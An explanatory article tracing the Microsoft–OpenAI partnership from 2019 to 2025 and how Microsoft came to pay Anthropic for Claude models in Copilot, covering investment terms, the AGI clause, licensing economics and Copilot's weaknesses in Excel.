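# Microsoft, OpenAI and Anthropic: How Claude Came to Power Copilot Cowork, and What Followed

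## The Microsoft–OpenAI bargain and how Copilot depended on it, 2019–2023

Copilot Cowork is an AI system for office work that Microsoft announced on 9 March 2026. A user describes a job, such as preparing papers for a meeting, and the system does it using email, documents and spreadsheets. Microsoft built it with technology from Anthropic, which makes the Claude models. Several commentators saw this as a change of alliance. Microsoft had by then committed about $13 billion to Anthropic's main rival, OpenAI, the maker of ChatGPT, and had run its office assistant only on OpenAI's models until 2025.

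That assistant is Microsoft 365 Copilot, a paid product for businesses that works inside Word, Excel, Outlook, Teams and a chat app. Whether Microsoft really changed partners depends on what it originally bought from OpenAI and what the purchase left out.

### Some terms

A model is the part of an AI system that turns input into output. In practice, it is a file of billions or trillions of numbers, called weights, and the code that runs them. Language models process text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words. A token is roughly three quarters of a word, according to an OpenAI rule of thumb repeated in the US Federal Trade Commission staff report *Partnerships Between Cloud Service Providers and AI Developers* (2025). A 1,500-word memo is therefore about 2,000 tokens. Suppliers usually charge per token for both input and output.

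A model on its own only returns output. An agent is an AI system that plans and carries out multi-step tasks with software tools. A model becomes part of an agent through the agent harness, the software around it that provides tools, files, memory and a loop of planning, acting and checking. A company can buy the model from one supplier and write the harness itself, or buy both. Agents use far more tokens than chatbots because the harness calls the model again at every step and tends to resend much of what has happened so far.

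Microsoft uses the word "tenant" for one organisation's separate, administered space within its cloud services, which holds that organisation's email, files and user accounts.

### What each side wanted in 2019

OpenAI began in 2015 as a non-profit research laboratory and soon ran short of money for computing. In its July 2019 announcement, OpenAI (2019) explained that its research required "a lot of capital for computational power", but that building a product, the obvious remedy, "would mean changing our focus". It chose instead to license some of its technology, with Microsoft as the preferred partner for selling it. Its stated goal was artificial general intelligence (AGI), which it described as a system able to master a field to the level of a world expert, and to master more fields than any one person can. Despite its plan to leave products to others, OpenAI released ChatGPT in November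 2022.

A year and a half before the deal, Microsoft's executives doubted that OpenAI's research would help them, although the chief technology officer, Kevin Scott, worried that the laboratory might "storm off to Amazon in a huff", according to TechCentral.ie. In June 2019 Scott and the finance chief, Amy Hood, asked Microsoft's board in a confidential memo to approve a $1 billion investment in OpenAI. The memo became public as an exhibit in the lawsuit that Elon Musk, one of OpenAI's founders, brought against the company. According to GeekWire, Scott warned the board that Google had pulled ahead with its own infrastructure for training AI and that Microsoft was "scrambling to replicate" the results. He said that building a programme without OpenAI would be "time-consuming and risky", because Microsoft lacked the people and the experience. He also wanted a "frontier AI workload" for Azure,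 Microsoft's cloud computing business, meaning a customer demanding enough to force Microsoft to improve the platform.

Microsoft was buying a research programme it lacked and a test load for its data centres, while OpenAI was buying computing time.

### The money, and how much of it was cash

Microsoft (2019) announced a $1 billion investment in OpenAI in July 2019. A second investment followed in March 2021. The best public guide to it is *Microsoft Corporation’s partnership with OpenAI, Inc* (2025), the decision in which Britain's Competition and Markets Authority (CMA) explained why it would not treat the partnership as a merger, but the CMA redacted the amount at the companies' request. Quartz, reporting on the Musk trial, gave it as $2 billion. Microsoft (2023) described the third, in January 2023, only as a "multiyear, multibillion dollar investment"; the CMA put it at $10 billion.

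Those three sums total $13 billion, which matches the "total funding commitments of $13 billion" that Microsoft first disclosed in a quarterly filing in October 2024, as GeekWire noted then. The FTC staff's figure of $13.75 billion includes a reported $750 million from a later funding round.

Microsoft committed to invest $10 billion in OpenAI in early 2023 but did not hand over the full sum then, as many accounts wrongly report. Albergotti (2023), in *OpenAI has received just a fraction of Microsoft’s $10 billion investment*, cited people familiar with the agreement who said that the money came in tranches and that a significant portion was cloud computing. Microsoft's later accounts support the claim about tranches. Windows Central's *Microsoft obscures OpenAI's $11.5 billion loss last quarter* quotes a filing showing that the company had funded $11.6 billion of the $13 billion by 30 September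 2025. The annual report for fiscal 2026 raised that to $11.9 billion, according to CentrumXP, a Polish site that covers Microsoft.

The Information found from internal data that the 2019 deal also included so many Azure credits that OpenAI could train its models on Microsoft's servers practically for free, and that OpenAI had brought in almost no revenue as an Azure customer. None of these sources gives the split between cash and credit for the whole $13 billion.

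Credit costs the investor less than its face value, and the AI developer spends it on the investor's own product. The FTC staff call this "circular spending" and found it in all three partnerships they studied. One cloud company, which they did not name, saw little downside in such a commitment because it could resell the hardware's capacity or use it internally if the AI developer ran out of money.

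### What Microsoft got for it

Microsoft's rights changed with each contract. Publicly, the 2019 arrangement made Microsoft the "preferred partner" for selling OpenAI's technology, but according to the CMA, the contract made Microsoft solely responsible for commercialising whatever came out of the partnership. In 2020 Microsoft gained an exclusive licence to GPT-3, the language model that first drew wide attention to OpenAI. The 2021 contract let OpenAI sell some things itself.

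The 2023 contract, which had a term of about eight years, gave Microsoft an exclusive licence to OpenAI's intellectual property. The licence shut out third parties, but OpenAI kept identical rights, so both companies could build products on the same models and sell them to the same customers. The contract also reserved certain technology for OpenAI alone, including anything relating to AGI.

A separate clause required OpenAI to host all its models and services solely on Azure. A business that kept its data with Amazon or Google could buy from OpenAI directly, but it could not get the models from its own cloud provider. For three years Microsoft was the only cloud provider selling OpenAI's models to other businesses (Muppidi and Holmes, *Microsoft Has Generated More Than $30 Billion in Revenue From OpenAI's Technology*). The companies loosened these terms in October 2025 and made Microsoft's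 licence non-exclusive in April 2026 (Ars Technica, *OpenAI ends its exclusive partnership with Microsoft*, 2026).

Microsoft's investment did not give it control of OpenAI, which was a risk for a company about to put OpenAI's models into most of its software. Under the 2023 contract Microsoft could not appoint a director, and OpenAI's non-profit parent ran the business. Microsoft's profits from the investment were also capped. According to GeekWire's report of the trial, Microsoft's president, Brad Smith, projected in a January 2023 memo to the board that the $13 billion investment would return $92 billion, about seven times the stake. The CMA concluded that Microsoft had a high level of influence over OpenAI's commercial policy but did not determine it.

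### The revenue share

Under their agreement, Microsoft and OpenAI each paid the other a share of revenue. The CMA confirms this but doesn't give the rates. Muppidi, Holmes and Palazzolo of The Information reported that the original agreement entitled Microsoft to 20 percent of OpenAI's revenue through 2030. Microsoft's rate to OpenAI was also about 20 percent, according to an unnamed TechCrunch source cited by The Decoder, but neither company has confirmed that figure.

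At those rates, if a law firm paid OpenAI $100 for ChatGPT subscriptions, $20 went to Microsoft. If the firm paid Microsoft $100 to use an OpenAI model on Azure, about $20 went to OpenAI. The companies offset these payments against each other, so leaked figures for 2024 and 2025 show only the net amount Microsoft received and give only a minimum for OpenAI's revenue.

The two revenue shares were far from equal. Holmes and Liu, in *OpenAI’s Revenue Surprise; Nvidia Could Spark a Talent War with TSMC*, found that OpenAI's cut of Azure sales made up just 5 percent of its annualised revenue. Nearly all the rest came from customers who dealt with OpenAI directly, and Microsoft took a fifth of that. When a customer chose ChatGPT over Copilot, Microsoft lost the sale but still received a share of OpenAI's revenue from it.

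### OpenAI's models in Microsoft's products

GitHub Copilot, which suggests code as a programmer types, was the first product to show the licence's value. GitHub, the code-hosting site that Microsoft owns, previewed it in June 2021. In January 2023 Microsoft promised to deploy OpenAI's models across its consumer and enterprise products, and the next month it added a chatbot to its search engine, Bing. Developers could pay to use the same models through the Azure OpenAI Service.

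Microsoft presented Microsoft 365 Copilot in March 2023 and began selling it to large businesses on 1 November, for $30 per user per month on top of their existing Office subscription. When an employee types a request in Word or Teams, Copilot searches the organisation's Microsoft 365 data for emails, files and chats that the employee is allowed to open. It adds the relevant passages to the request and sends both to a model, whose answer appears in the application. In this form Copilot was an assistant rather than an agent, because it drafted and summarised text but left the rest of the work to the employee.

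Microsoft owned nearly every part of that chain except the model, from the documents' format to the servers. Kahn (2026) writes in Fortune's *Microsoft lost its way in the AI race* that the Copilot products ran exclusively on OpenAI's GPT models, and that the partnership barred Microsoft from training its own models beyond a certain size. In 2023 this did not look like a sacrifice, since GPT was well ahead of every other model. By November of that year, Albergotti observed, OpenAI's technology was so central to Windows, Office and GitHub that any trouble with it would affect Microsoft's results.

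### Licensing, hosting and paying per use

How much a Copilot answer costs Microsoft depends on the terms under which it uses the model, and this explains much of what happened in 2026.

Under a licence like the one Microsoft had from OpenAI, the licensee holds the model and runs it on its own machines. It pays for the licence in some agreed way, here through investment and a share of sales, and also covers the cost of chips, buildings and electricity. Chips being used for Copilot cannot be rented to Azure customers, but the licensee does not pay an outside supplier for each token.

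When a buyer pays per use, by contrast, the developer runs the model, or has a cloud company run it, and the buyer sends requests through an application programming interface (API), a channel by which one program calls another. The buyer pays for every token, at a price that includes the developer's profit. A cloud company that hosts a developer's model makes it available on its platform, charges its own customers for using it, and passes part of the money to the developer. Hosting a model does not by itself entitle the cloud company to use it in its own products at cost.

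Charging customers a flat monthly fee is riskier for Microsoft when it pays for a model by use than when it holds a licence. At a hypothetical price of $5 per million tokens, an employee who asks Copilot ten questions every working day, at 5,000 tokens each, uses about 1.1 million tokens a month, or $5.50 of a $30 fee. If the same employee uses an agent that takes 50 steps per task, at 20,000 tokens a step, each task costs $5 and six tasks use up the fee. Kahn gives this as the reason Microsoft later moved towards charging for use, since it has to pay the vendor for tokens when Copilot runs on models Microsoft does not own.

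The licence also protected Microsoft if OpenAI failed. In a remark that the FTC staff quote, Microsoft's chief executive, Satya Nadella, said that if OpenAI disappeared tomorrow, "we have all of the rights to continue the innovation". The licence would not help Microsoft if another company made a better model.

### Anthropic

Anthropic eventually did so, at least for many office tasks. Dario Amodei, who had led research at OpenAI, founded the company in 2021 with his sister Daniela and several other former OpenAI colleagues. It develops the Claude models and sells them mostly to businesses. Its early backers were Microsoft's two largest competitors in cloud computing. Google invested $550 million in early 2023 and agreed that October to invest up to $2 billion more. Amazon pledged up to $4 billion the same autumn and doubled that a year later. Both hold non-voting shares, according to reporting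 cited by FTC staff. As OpenAI had done with Microsoft, Anthropic agreed to buy cloud services from its investors, committing at least $4 billion to Amazon and $3 billion to Google. At the end of 2023, Microsoft owned no part of Anthropic and had no licence to Claude.

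## How the exclusive arrangement loosened, November 2023 to October 2025

On 17 November 2023, sixteen days after Microsoft began selling Microsoft 365 Copilot to large businesses, OpenAI's board dismissed its chief executive, Sam Altman. Four days later OpenAI announced that he would return. Microsoft's contract with OpenAI did not change that week, but over the next two years the companies rewrote much of it, until OpenAI could buy computing power from anyone and Microsoft could try to build the most advanced models itself.

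### The removal and return of Sam Altman

The board of the non-profit that controlled OpenAI dismissed Altman, accusing him of not being "consistently candid" with it. The CMA found that the decision had nothing to do with Microsoft, which learned of it less than an hour before the public did. "I was pretty surprised, to say the least," Nadella testified in 2026, according to Courthouse News.

Microsoft prepared to hire OpenAI's staff. Court exhibits reviewed by GeekWire show that by Saturday evening its lawyers had drawn up the papers for a new subsidiary, Microsoft RAI Inc. Microsoft estimated that matching the pay and unvested shares of the people it expected to hire would cost roughly $25 billion. On Sunday night Nadella announced that Altman would lead a new research laboratory at Microsoft. On Monday a large majority of OpenAI's employees threatened to follow him unless the board reinstated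 him and resigned. On Tuesday evening OpenAI announced Altman's return, with a largely new board.

Altman consulted Microsoft's executives by text message about who should sit on that board. GeekWire reported from the trial that Nadella objected to Diane Greene, who had run Google's cloud business, and Bing Gordon, a former Amazon director, because of their ties to competitors. Microsoft did not get its way on Larry Summers, the former US Treasury secretary. Its president, Brad Smith, thought it "too risky" to leave Altman's future to Summers, who joined the board anyway. That fits the CMA's description of Microsoft as "an influential actor, rather than a driver". The regulator concluded that Altman might not have returned without Microsoft's job offers, but that OpenAI's own staff and executives also helped force the board to reinstate him.

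Microsoft gained very little formal power from the crisis. In December 2023 it got the right to send a non-voting observer to OpenAI's board, and it gave up that right in July 2024. Its 2019 and 2021 contracts had let it appoint a full director, but it never did.

Microsoft's reasons for seeking alternatives to OpenAI predated the November 2023 crisis. Nadella had worried about depending on OpenAI since at least April 2022, when he wrote in an email that he did not want Microsoft to become IBM while OpenAI became the next Microsoft. IBM had licensed the operating system for its personal computer from Microsoft in the early 1980s, and Microsoft ended up with the more valuable business. Nadella testified that the OpenAI deal meant "taking a massive dependency", according to GeekWire. Microsoft could not build one supercomputer for OpenAI and another for itself, so its own AI teams went short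 of computing power. The crisis showed that the danger was real, since OpenAI's board, on which Microsoft had no seat, had nearly driven out most of the staff at Copilot's model supplier.

### Mistral and Inflection

Microsoft made two deals with other AI developers in early 2024. The first, in February, was with Mistral AI, a French company. Microsoft agreed to supply Mistral with computing power, sell Mistral's models to Azure customers and explore joint work on specialised models, including some for European governments. An Associated Press report published by Fortune, *Microsoft just invested in the OpenAI of Europe* (2024), suggested that the deal could reduce Microsoft's reliance on OpenAI.

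That is hard to believe given the sums involved. Microsoft put $16 million into Mistral, according to Fortune China (2024), or about an eight-hundredth of what it had committed to OpenAI. *The rise of ‘intelligent’ partnerships*, a review by the law firm Linklaters, records that the CMA declined jurisdiction over the deal in May 2024, partly because Microsoft would own less than 1 percent of Mistral. Developers on Azure got another model to choose from, while Copilot kept using OpenAI's.

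In a second deal, which went further, Microsoft hired Mustafa Suleyman on 19 March 2024. Suleyman had co-founded the AI laboratory DeepMind and later Inflection, a start-up with a chatbot called Pi. According to the CMA's *Microsoft Corporation’s hiring of certain former employees of Inflection*, almost all of Inflection's team moved with him, and Microsoft took a non-exclusive licence to the start-up's technology. The regulator treated this as a merger, reasoning that a team and its know-how can amount to a business even if the company itself stays behind. It cleared the deal that September because Inflection was too weak a competitor to matter. Pi had few users, and none of the potential business customers who had looked at Inflection's models saw anything that made them more attractive than established rivals' models.

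Microsoft had therefore hired people who could build models but still had no model that could replace GPT. Nadella told employees in *Mustafa Suleyman, DeepMind and Inflection Co-founder, joins Microsoft to lead Copilot* (2024) that Suleyman would run a new division, Microsoft AI, responsible for the consumer version of Copilot, the Bing search engine and the Edge browser. Another executive, Rajesh Jha, remained in charge of Copilot for Microsoft 365, the product for businesses. In the same memo, Nadella called OpenAI Microsoft's "most strategic and important partnership", and he had told Altman about the hires the day before. The OpenAI contract also held the new division back, because it limited Microsoft's own models until October 2025.

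### Computing power and the January 2025 change

OpenAI was looking beyond Microsoft too. In August 2023 it launched ChatGPT Enterprise. Microsoft told the CMA that the product was aimed directly at Microsoft's business customers. In 2024 OpenAI made a deal with Apple, and that October it raised $6.6 billion from investors including Thrive Capital, SoftBank and Nvidia. Microsoft also invested in the round, but OpenAI now depended less on Microsoft's money.

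OpenAI also changed what it told the British regulator. It first maintained that Microsoft had no material influence over it, but in September 2024 it filed a new submission about Microsoft's position in relation to five "critical inputs" to its business, with examples of how Microsoft had used these as leverage. The published decision leaves out the details. OpenAI made this complaint about its largest investor in writing to a public authority, whereas most accounts of friction between the companies rest on unnamed sources.

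The dispute was mainly about computing power. OpenAI's needs were growing fast, and Altman complained about Microsoft's ability to meet them, according to Windows Central. The CMA found that Microsoft could put significant pressure on OpenAI because it controlled the supply.

On 21 January 2025 Microsoft (2025) announced that it would give up exclusivity over OpenAI's new computing capacity in return for a right of first refusal. OpenAI would have to offer Microsoft the business first, but could rent whatever Microsoft did not supply from another company, such as Oracle. It could use that capacity to train models or run ChatGPT, but not for its API, which stayed on Azure. Microsoft also allowed OpenAI to build its own capacity, mainly for research and training. On the same day OpenAI announced the Stargate Project, a venture with SoftBank, Oracle and the investment company MGX that planned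 to put an initial $100 billion into American data centres.

This was the first real change to the exclusive arrangement, but a limited one. Microsoft kept its licence, its revenue share and the API until 2030, and OpenAI promised to buy more from Azure. The change also meant that Microsoft no longer had to build every data centre OpenAI wanted, and it strengthened Microsoft's argument to the CMA that it was no longer OpenAI's exclusive supplier "in practice". When the CMA decided in March 2025 that Microsoft did not control OpenAI, it gave particular weight to OpenAI's reduced reliance on Microsoft for computing.

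### The AGI clause

The January announcement left in place a clause that could have cut Microsoft off from OpenAI's future models. Since 2019 OpenAI had licensed only its "pre-AGI technologies" to Microsoft. OpenAI had insisted on this condition, according to The Daily Star's *OpenAI’s AGI chase is a tricky mix of concept and contract*. OpenAI's board alone could declare that AGI had arrived. If it did, Microsoft would have kept the models it already had but risked losing access to later ones, as TechRepublic's *Microsoft, OpenAI Rewrite Partnership Rules Amid AGI Power Rebalance* explains. In the worst case, Copilot would have been stuck with ageing models while OpenAI sold newer ones to the same customers.

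The clause depended on how AGI was defined. OpenAI's charter describes it as "highly autonomous systems that outperform humans at most economically valuable work", which is too vague to settle a dispute worth billions. *Tracking the history of the now-deceased OpenAI Microsoft AGI clause* (Willison, 2026) cites an investigation by The Information, which reported that the 2023 contract added a financial test. Under the reported test, OpenAI would achieve AGI when it had systems able to generate about $100 billion in profit, the combined total of the caps on its early investors' profits.

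Thurrott's *Microsoft, OpenAI Tied AGI Metric to Profits, Not Intelligence* judged the test "decidedly in Microsoft's favor", because OpenAI had never made a profit and the partnership would last "basically forever". Thurrott assumed the $100 billion was an annual figure. Willison's account gives it as a total over all years, and the test required only that the systems be able to earn that much, not that OpenAI had already earned it. OpenAI therefore had more room to declare AGI early than Thurrott supposed.

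The reports also conflict on how much Microsoft stood to lose. According to The Decoder, one source told The Information that Microsoft would get everything OpenAI developed by 2030, AGI or not. The CMA recorded that OpenAI kept exclusive rights to AGI. The CMA's account is safer to rely on because the regulator had the companies' own evidence about the contract.

Microsoft wanted a change partly because it was reportedly worried that OpenAI would declare AGI prematurely (Fortune, 2025). Others saw the AGI clause as leverage for ending or renegotiating Microsoft's rights. The contract also kept Microsoft from pursuing AGI by itself. The Decoder describes a complete bar until 2030, while TechRepublic describes a bar on using OpenAI's research to pursue it.

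OpenAI had less to fear from the clause, which mostly worked in its favour. But it needed Microsoft's consent for something else, and giving up the clause was a valuable concession it could offer in return.

### The October 2025 agreement

In December 2024 OpenAI announced a plan to turn its profit-making arm into a public benefit corporation, a business with normal shares and a stated public purpose. It needed permission to make this change. The old caps on profits made it harder to raise money, and a large investment led by SoftBank depended on OpenAI completing the conversion by the end of 2025.

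Microsoft could block OpenAI's conversion. According to documents that GeekWire examined, the 2019 agreement required investors' approval for "Major Decisions", weighted by how much each had invested, and Microsoft had supplied 85 percent of the money. Michael Wetter, a Microsoft executive, testified that the company had "zero voting rights" on the board but that its approval right covered the conversion.

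Microsoft and OpenAI then had to agree how large a stake Microsoft would receive in exchange for its capped claim on profits. The lower OpenAI's valuation, the larger that stake would be. Morgan Stanley, working for Microsoft, valued OpenAI at $122 billion to $177 billion, while Goldman Sachs, working for OpenAI, valued it at $353 billion. A memorandum signed on 11 September 2025 set Microsoft's stake at 32.5 percent. In a three-sentence joint statement published by OpenAI (2025), the companies disclosed only that they had a non-binding understanding and were working on a final contract.

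They completed the deal on 28 October. The right-hand column below follows the terms that OpenAI (2025) published that day.

| Subject | Before | From 28 October 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Microsoft's stake | A capped share of profits | About 27 percent of the new company, worth about $135 billion |
| Models and products | Licence to 2030, without AGI | Licence to 2032, with AGI but without OpenAI's consumer hardware |
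| Declaring AGI | OpenAI's board alone | OpenAI declares it and an independent expert panel verifies it |
| New computing power | Right of first refusal for Microsoft | Free choice for OpenAI, which commits to a further $250 billion of Azure services |
| OpenAI's API | Azure only | Azure only until AGI, except for US national security customers |
| OpenAI's joint products with other companies | Restricted | Some permitted: API products on Azure only, others on any cloud |
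| Microsoft's own work on AGI | Barred, at least with OpenAI's research | Permitted, alone or with other companies |
| Revenue share | Through 2030 | Until the panel verifies AGI, with payments over a longer period |

Microsoft's stake in OpenAI fell from 32.5 to 27 percent because new investors, including SoftBank, received shares. Even so, the stake was now worth more on paper than the $92 billion return Smith had projected in 2023, and Microsoft's return no longer had a cap.

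For Copilot, the licence mattered more than the shares. Under the agreement, Microsoft's access to OpenAI's confidential research methods ends in 2030, or earlier if the panel verifies AGI. Its rights to the model weights and to the code that runs and adapts the models last until 2032, whatever the panel decides. Microsoft needs these rights to keep Copilot working. A declaration of AGI would still have ended its exclusive licence, its exclusive hosting of the API and the revenue share. The companies' next amendment, in April 2026, removed what was left of the AGI clause, as Willison worked out from its wording.

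The $250 billion is harder to assess because OpenAI's announcement gives no period for the purchases and the sum is about twelve times the 2025 revenue that GeekWire reports for OpenAI. OpenAI could pay it only by growing very quickly or raising far more capital. Still, the commitment is signed, and it gave Microsoft a reason to accept losing its right of first refusal.

Microsoft's new freedom came with a limit on computing, which applied to its models if it used OpenAI's technology to develop AGI before anyone had declared that AGI had been reached. The companies set that limit well above what developers were then using to train leading models, so it did not restrict Microsoft in the near term. OpenAI gained the right to release some models with open weights, which anyone can download and run.

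### Estrangement or an orderly end to exclusivity

Windows Central says Microsoft and OpenAI have had "a rocky relationship for a while", and there is good evidence for that. OpenAI complained about Microsoft to a regulator, and the two sides' bankers gave valuations of OpenAI that differed by a factor of two or more. TechRepublic reported that weeks of silence before the October deal fed speculation that the partnership was deteriorating. Six days after the deal closed, OpenAI signed a seven-year, $38 billion contract with Amazon Web Services, the cloud business Microsoft's executives had once feared losing OpenAI to.

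The contracts suggest much less conflict, since Microsoft agreed to each change and received something for it. It gained more Azure business in January 2025, then a further $250 billion of Azure business in October, along with two more years of model rights and an uncapped stake. ITPro's *Microsoft gives OpenAI restructuring plans the green light* took the terms to mean that Microsoft "still wins in the long run". OpenAI got its conversion, access to new investors and a choice of suppliers. The old arrangement no longer suited either company, because OpenAI needed more computing than one supplier could provide and Microsoft did not want to depend on one laboratory.

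In February 2026, Microsoft and OpenAI called their partnership "strong and central" in a joint statement on OpenAI's website, and added that deals like the one with Amazon "were always contemplated". They issued the statement to reassure people on a day when OpenAI announced new funding and new partners, so it is poor evidence of how well the companies got on, but better evidence about their contract, which had allowed some use of other clouds since January 2025.

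The two accounts are compatible. Microsoft and OpenAI fought over the terms for loosening their agreement, but neither tried to end it. Afterward, Microsoft was still OpenAI's largest outside shareholder and still received its most advanced models.

The exclusivity had mostly bound OpenAI, and the published terms did not require Microsoft to buy models only from OpenAI. Microsoft had offered a Mistral model on Azure since November 2023, and in September 2025, a month before the new agreement, it added the first Claude models to Copilot.

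## Why Microsoft began paying for Claude, summer to November 2025

In the summer of 2025, Microsoft's licence still let it run OpenAI's models in Copilot without paying a fee for each request. Microsoft decided to buy Claude from Anthropic anyway, paying for what it used. By November it had also agreed to invest in Anthropic, and Anthropic had agreed to spend at least six times that amount on Azure.

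Most of what outsiders know about the first decision comes from an October 2026 article by Aaron Holmes of The Information, *How Microsoft’s New Office Chief Fixed Copilot and Won Over Nadella*, and from a detailed summary by the newsletter writer Michael Parekh (2026), *AI: Microsoft’s Copilot evolving to ‘a Costco of AI’*. The article gives much of the credit to Charles Lamanna, the executive who proposed the purchase. When it appeared, he had just taken charge of Office, and people inside Microsoft were discussing him as a possible successor to Nadella. Several of the quotations are Lamanna's own, so the account may flatter him, but other evidence supports parts of it.

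### What was wrong with Copilot in Excel

Holmes reports that customers complained to Microsoft that summer that Copilot had too many bugs and handled Excel and PowerPoint tasks poorly. About a year earlier, *Microsoft Customers Pause on Office AI Assistant Due to Budgets, Bugs*, also by Holmes, had already described a lukewarm response to the assistant because of its performance and cost, although many customers still expected it to improve. Microsoft itself advised customers not to use some new Copilot features in Excel when they needed accurate results, according to Kelly's *Microsoft touts new Copilot features in Excel*.

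Sales reflected this. In May 2026 Fortune reported that less than 4.5 percent of Microsoft 365's 450 million customers paid for Copilot. The share was probably even lower at the end of 2025. According to Parekh's summary, Copilot's corporate users more than doubled during 2026, to over 30 million, which implies about 15 million at the start of the year, or roughly 3 percent.

Spreadsheets are hard for language models because one wrong cell reference in a budget spoils every formula that depends on it, whereas a slightly clumsy summary of a report can still save its reader time. Doing a whole job in a spreadsheet is harder still. In Excel's Agent Mode, which Microsoft was then developing, the user states a goal and the model plans the steps. The model writes short programs that change the workbook, the software around the model runs them, and the model checks the result before going on. Mukul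 Singh, who built the feature, said in an interview published by Microsoft that adding a pivot table, which regroups and totals data, takes only five to ten lines of code. But the team wanted the agent to do anything a user might have in mind, and Singh blamed the project's many setbacks on having set that goal before any model was good enough.

Such a feature can seem useless for years and then become useful quite suddenly, because a modest improvement in the model's accuracy at each step can greatly increase how often the customer gets a correct result. If a model gets each step right 95 percent of the time, and its errors are independent and uncorrected, it completes a 20-step task correctly only 36 percent of the time. At 99 percent per step, it succeeds 82 percent of the time. These numbers are only illustrative, since real agents catch some of their own mistakes.

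Nadella has described Excel's progress similarly. On an earnings call in April 2026, he said of Agent Mode, "It sort of didn't work until it started working", because "the model showed up", according to a CNET report reposted in APH Networks' *Microsoft Is All-In on Agentic AI and Vibe Coding*. In early December he conceded that AI models had not been good enough for Copilot to do really complex work in Excel. Grumiaux (2026), in *Copilot dans Excel*, an article on the French site Clubic, pointed out that this admission came late, as businesses had been paying for the product since November 2023.

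These remarks are good evidence that the complaints were justified, because Nadella had no reason to invent a weakness in his own product. They are weaker evidence that Claude fixed it, because he did not name the model that "showed up", and by April 2026 Agent Mode could run on either OpenAI's or Anthropic's models. He also blamed the models, but customers had complained about bugs too, and a better model does not by itself fix bugs in the software around it.

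### Lamanna's proposal and Althoff's objection

In 2025, Lamanna, a Microsoft president, led a team that made Copilot products for particular business functions. Nadella had moved the team closer to Microsoft 365 Copilot in a reorganisation that also put Ryan Roslansky, the head of LinkedIn, in charge of Office. Lamanna and Roslansky both reported to Rajesh Jha, according to Tom Warren of The Verge. Lamanna went to Nadella and proposed paying Anthropic for its models to make Copilot better. He told The Information that the idea was "heresy" at the time.

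Judson Althoff, who ran Microsoft's commercial business, objected to the price. The price mattered because customers paid a flat monthly fee for Copilot and would not pay more when an answer came from Claude. At the list price of $30 a month, a Copilot user brings in $360 a year. Every $1 billion a year that Microsoft spent on Claude would use up the fees from about 2.8 million users, before other costs and the discounts that large customers negotiate. Microsoft had perhaps 15 million such users.

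The same figures also support Lamanna's case. Those 2.8 million users are about 0.6 percent of Microsoft 365's customers. If adding Claude led one customer in a hundred to start paying for Copilot, or kept that many from cancelling, Microsoft would take in about $1.6 billion a year. Whether the purchase made sense depended on how much better Claude was at the work customers cared about.

Lamanna answered that with demonstrations, which persuaded Nadella that Anthropic's models were better at the mathematics in Excel and at making good-looking PowerPoint slides. Nobody has published the demonstrations, and Lamanna, who presented them, wanted the purchase, so we can't tell how large the difference was or how fairly he chose the tasks. Others at Microsoft shared the impression, at least later. In the February 2026 post *Claude in Copilot?*, michaelgoad (2026), an employee in Microsoft's healthcare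 business, praised Claude's ability to understand structured data and reason across several sheets, which is usually a data analyst's work. But the post was promoting Copilot and included no controlled comparison.

Programming gave Microsoft a second reason to take Anthropic seriously. When the start-up Cursor built a strong agent into its code editor, Microsoft matched it in GitHub Copilot. Then in 2025 Anthropic released Claude Code, an agent that programmers run by typing commands in a text window. Nadella said in an interview that within about six months the integrated development environment, the editing program in which most developers had worked, "kind of faded away" (Constantin, 2026, *‘AI-first product building is unforgiving’, says Satya Nadella*). He credited Anthropic's model with the change. Microsoft owned one of the most popular editors but could not respond quickly.

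OpenAI's models were not quite free either, since they took up Microsoft's own chips, while Claude ran on other companies' machines. That made Claude somewhat less expensive by comparison, though Parekh does not mention this. Nor does he suggest that Microsoft wanted leverage over OpenAI, though the two companies were negotiating a new contract that summer. A second supplier would certainly have helped Microsoft in those talks, but the timing is the only evidence that this was a motive.

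### The argument against "model monogamy"

Whether or not Claude was better, Lamanna also thought it was dangerous to build Copilot for too long on the assumption of "model monogamy" (using only one maker's models), because Microsoft would "bake in too much dependence on that model's behaviors".

The dependence builds up in the harness. Engineers write instructions for the model, define the tools it can call and decide how the software should read its answers. They test the result and fix whatever goes wrong. Suppose a model often leaves the columns in a new table unlabeled. An engineer may add a reminder to the instructions, or code that inserts the labels afterwards. With a model that does label columns, that code might produce two rows of labels. One such patch is easy to remove, but after several years a product contains thousands, and few people remember which ones correct a general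 problem and which correct a quirk of one model.

A company that has fitted its software to one model can be legally free to change suppliers but unable to do so quickly. A rival model will perform worse than it should in that software, so tests will seem to show that the old model is better. Running two models from the start exposes patches that suit only one of them, because engineers have to find instructions and tools that work with both.

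Nadella's experience with Claude Code supports this argument. He concluded that when models improve in sudden jumps, "the form factor has to change quickly", and he advised developers not to fall in love with what they had built. He was talking about whole products and Lamanna about the code inside one, but in both cases a company that has fitted everything to today's model is at a disadvantage when a better one appears. By July 2026 Nadella was making the point more generally, saying on an earnings call that models are "an input" (Millward, 2026, *Microsoft CEO Nadella Touts AI Model Choice, Resilience*).

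There is a good argument for the opposite approach, fitting a model and its software closely together, which Microsoft later did itself. Microsoft AI's *Hill-Climbing MAI models for GitHub Copilot and Excel* (2026) describes training a model inside GitHub Copilot's harness and then improving it on Excel tests. The model matched a much more expensive OpenAI model on common tasks. A product that has to work with several models loses some of this benefit, and its maker has to test every change more than once. Lamanna was proposing a kind of insurance that would require extra engineering time as well as fees to Anthropic.

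His argument also justified only adding a second supplier, which could have been Google or Mistral. Microsoft chose Anthropic because of the quality of Claude's spreadsheets and slides.

### What Microsoft released in September 2025

Microsoft added Claude to two parts of Copilot on 24 September 2025. One was Researcher, an agent that searches the web and a user's work files and writes a report. The other was Copilot Studio, where companies build their own agents, for example to answer staff questions about expenses. Business users could now switch between OpenAI's and Anthropic's models in both, according to Bloomberg's *Microsoft Partners With OpenAI Rival Anthropic on AI Copilot* (2025). The rest of Copilot still ran on OpenAI's models.

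An administrator had to allow Anthropic's models for the tenant before employees could turn Claude on. Researcher's Claude option went first to customers in the Frontier program, Microsoft's early-access scheme for new Copilot features. Claude ran outside Microsoft's environment and under Anthropic's terms. It ran mainly on Amazon's or Google's hardware at the time, according to *Microsoft and Anthropic Form Alliance*. A bank that had chosen Copilot because its documents would stay in Microsoft's cloud now had to decide whether to send some of them elsewhere.

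The arrangement was odd for Microsoft too. Anthropic paid Amazon and Google for computing, so some of the money Microsoft spent on Claude helped pay its two largest cloud competitors.

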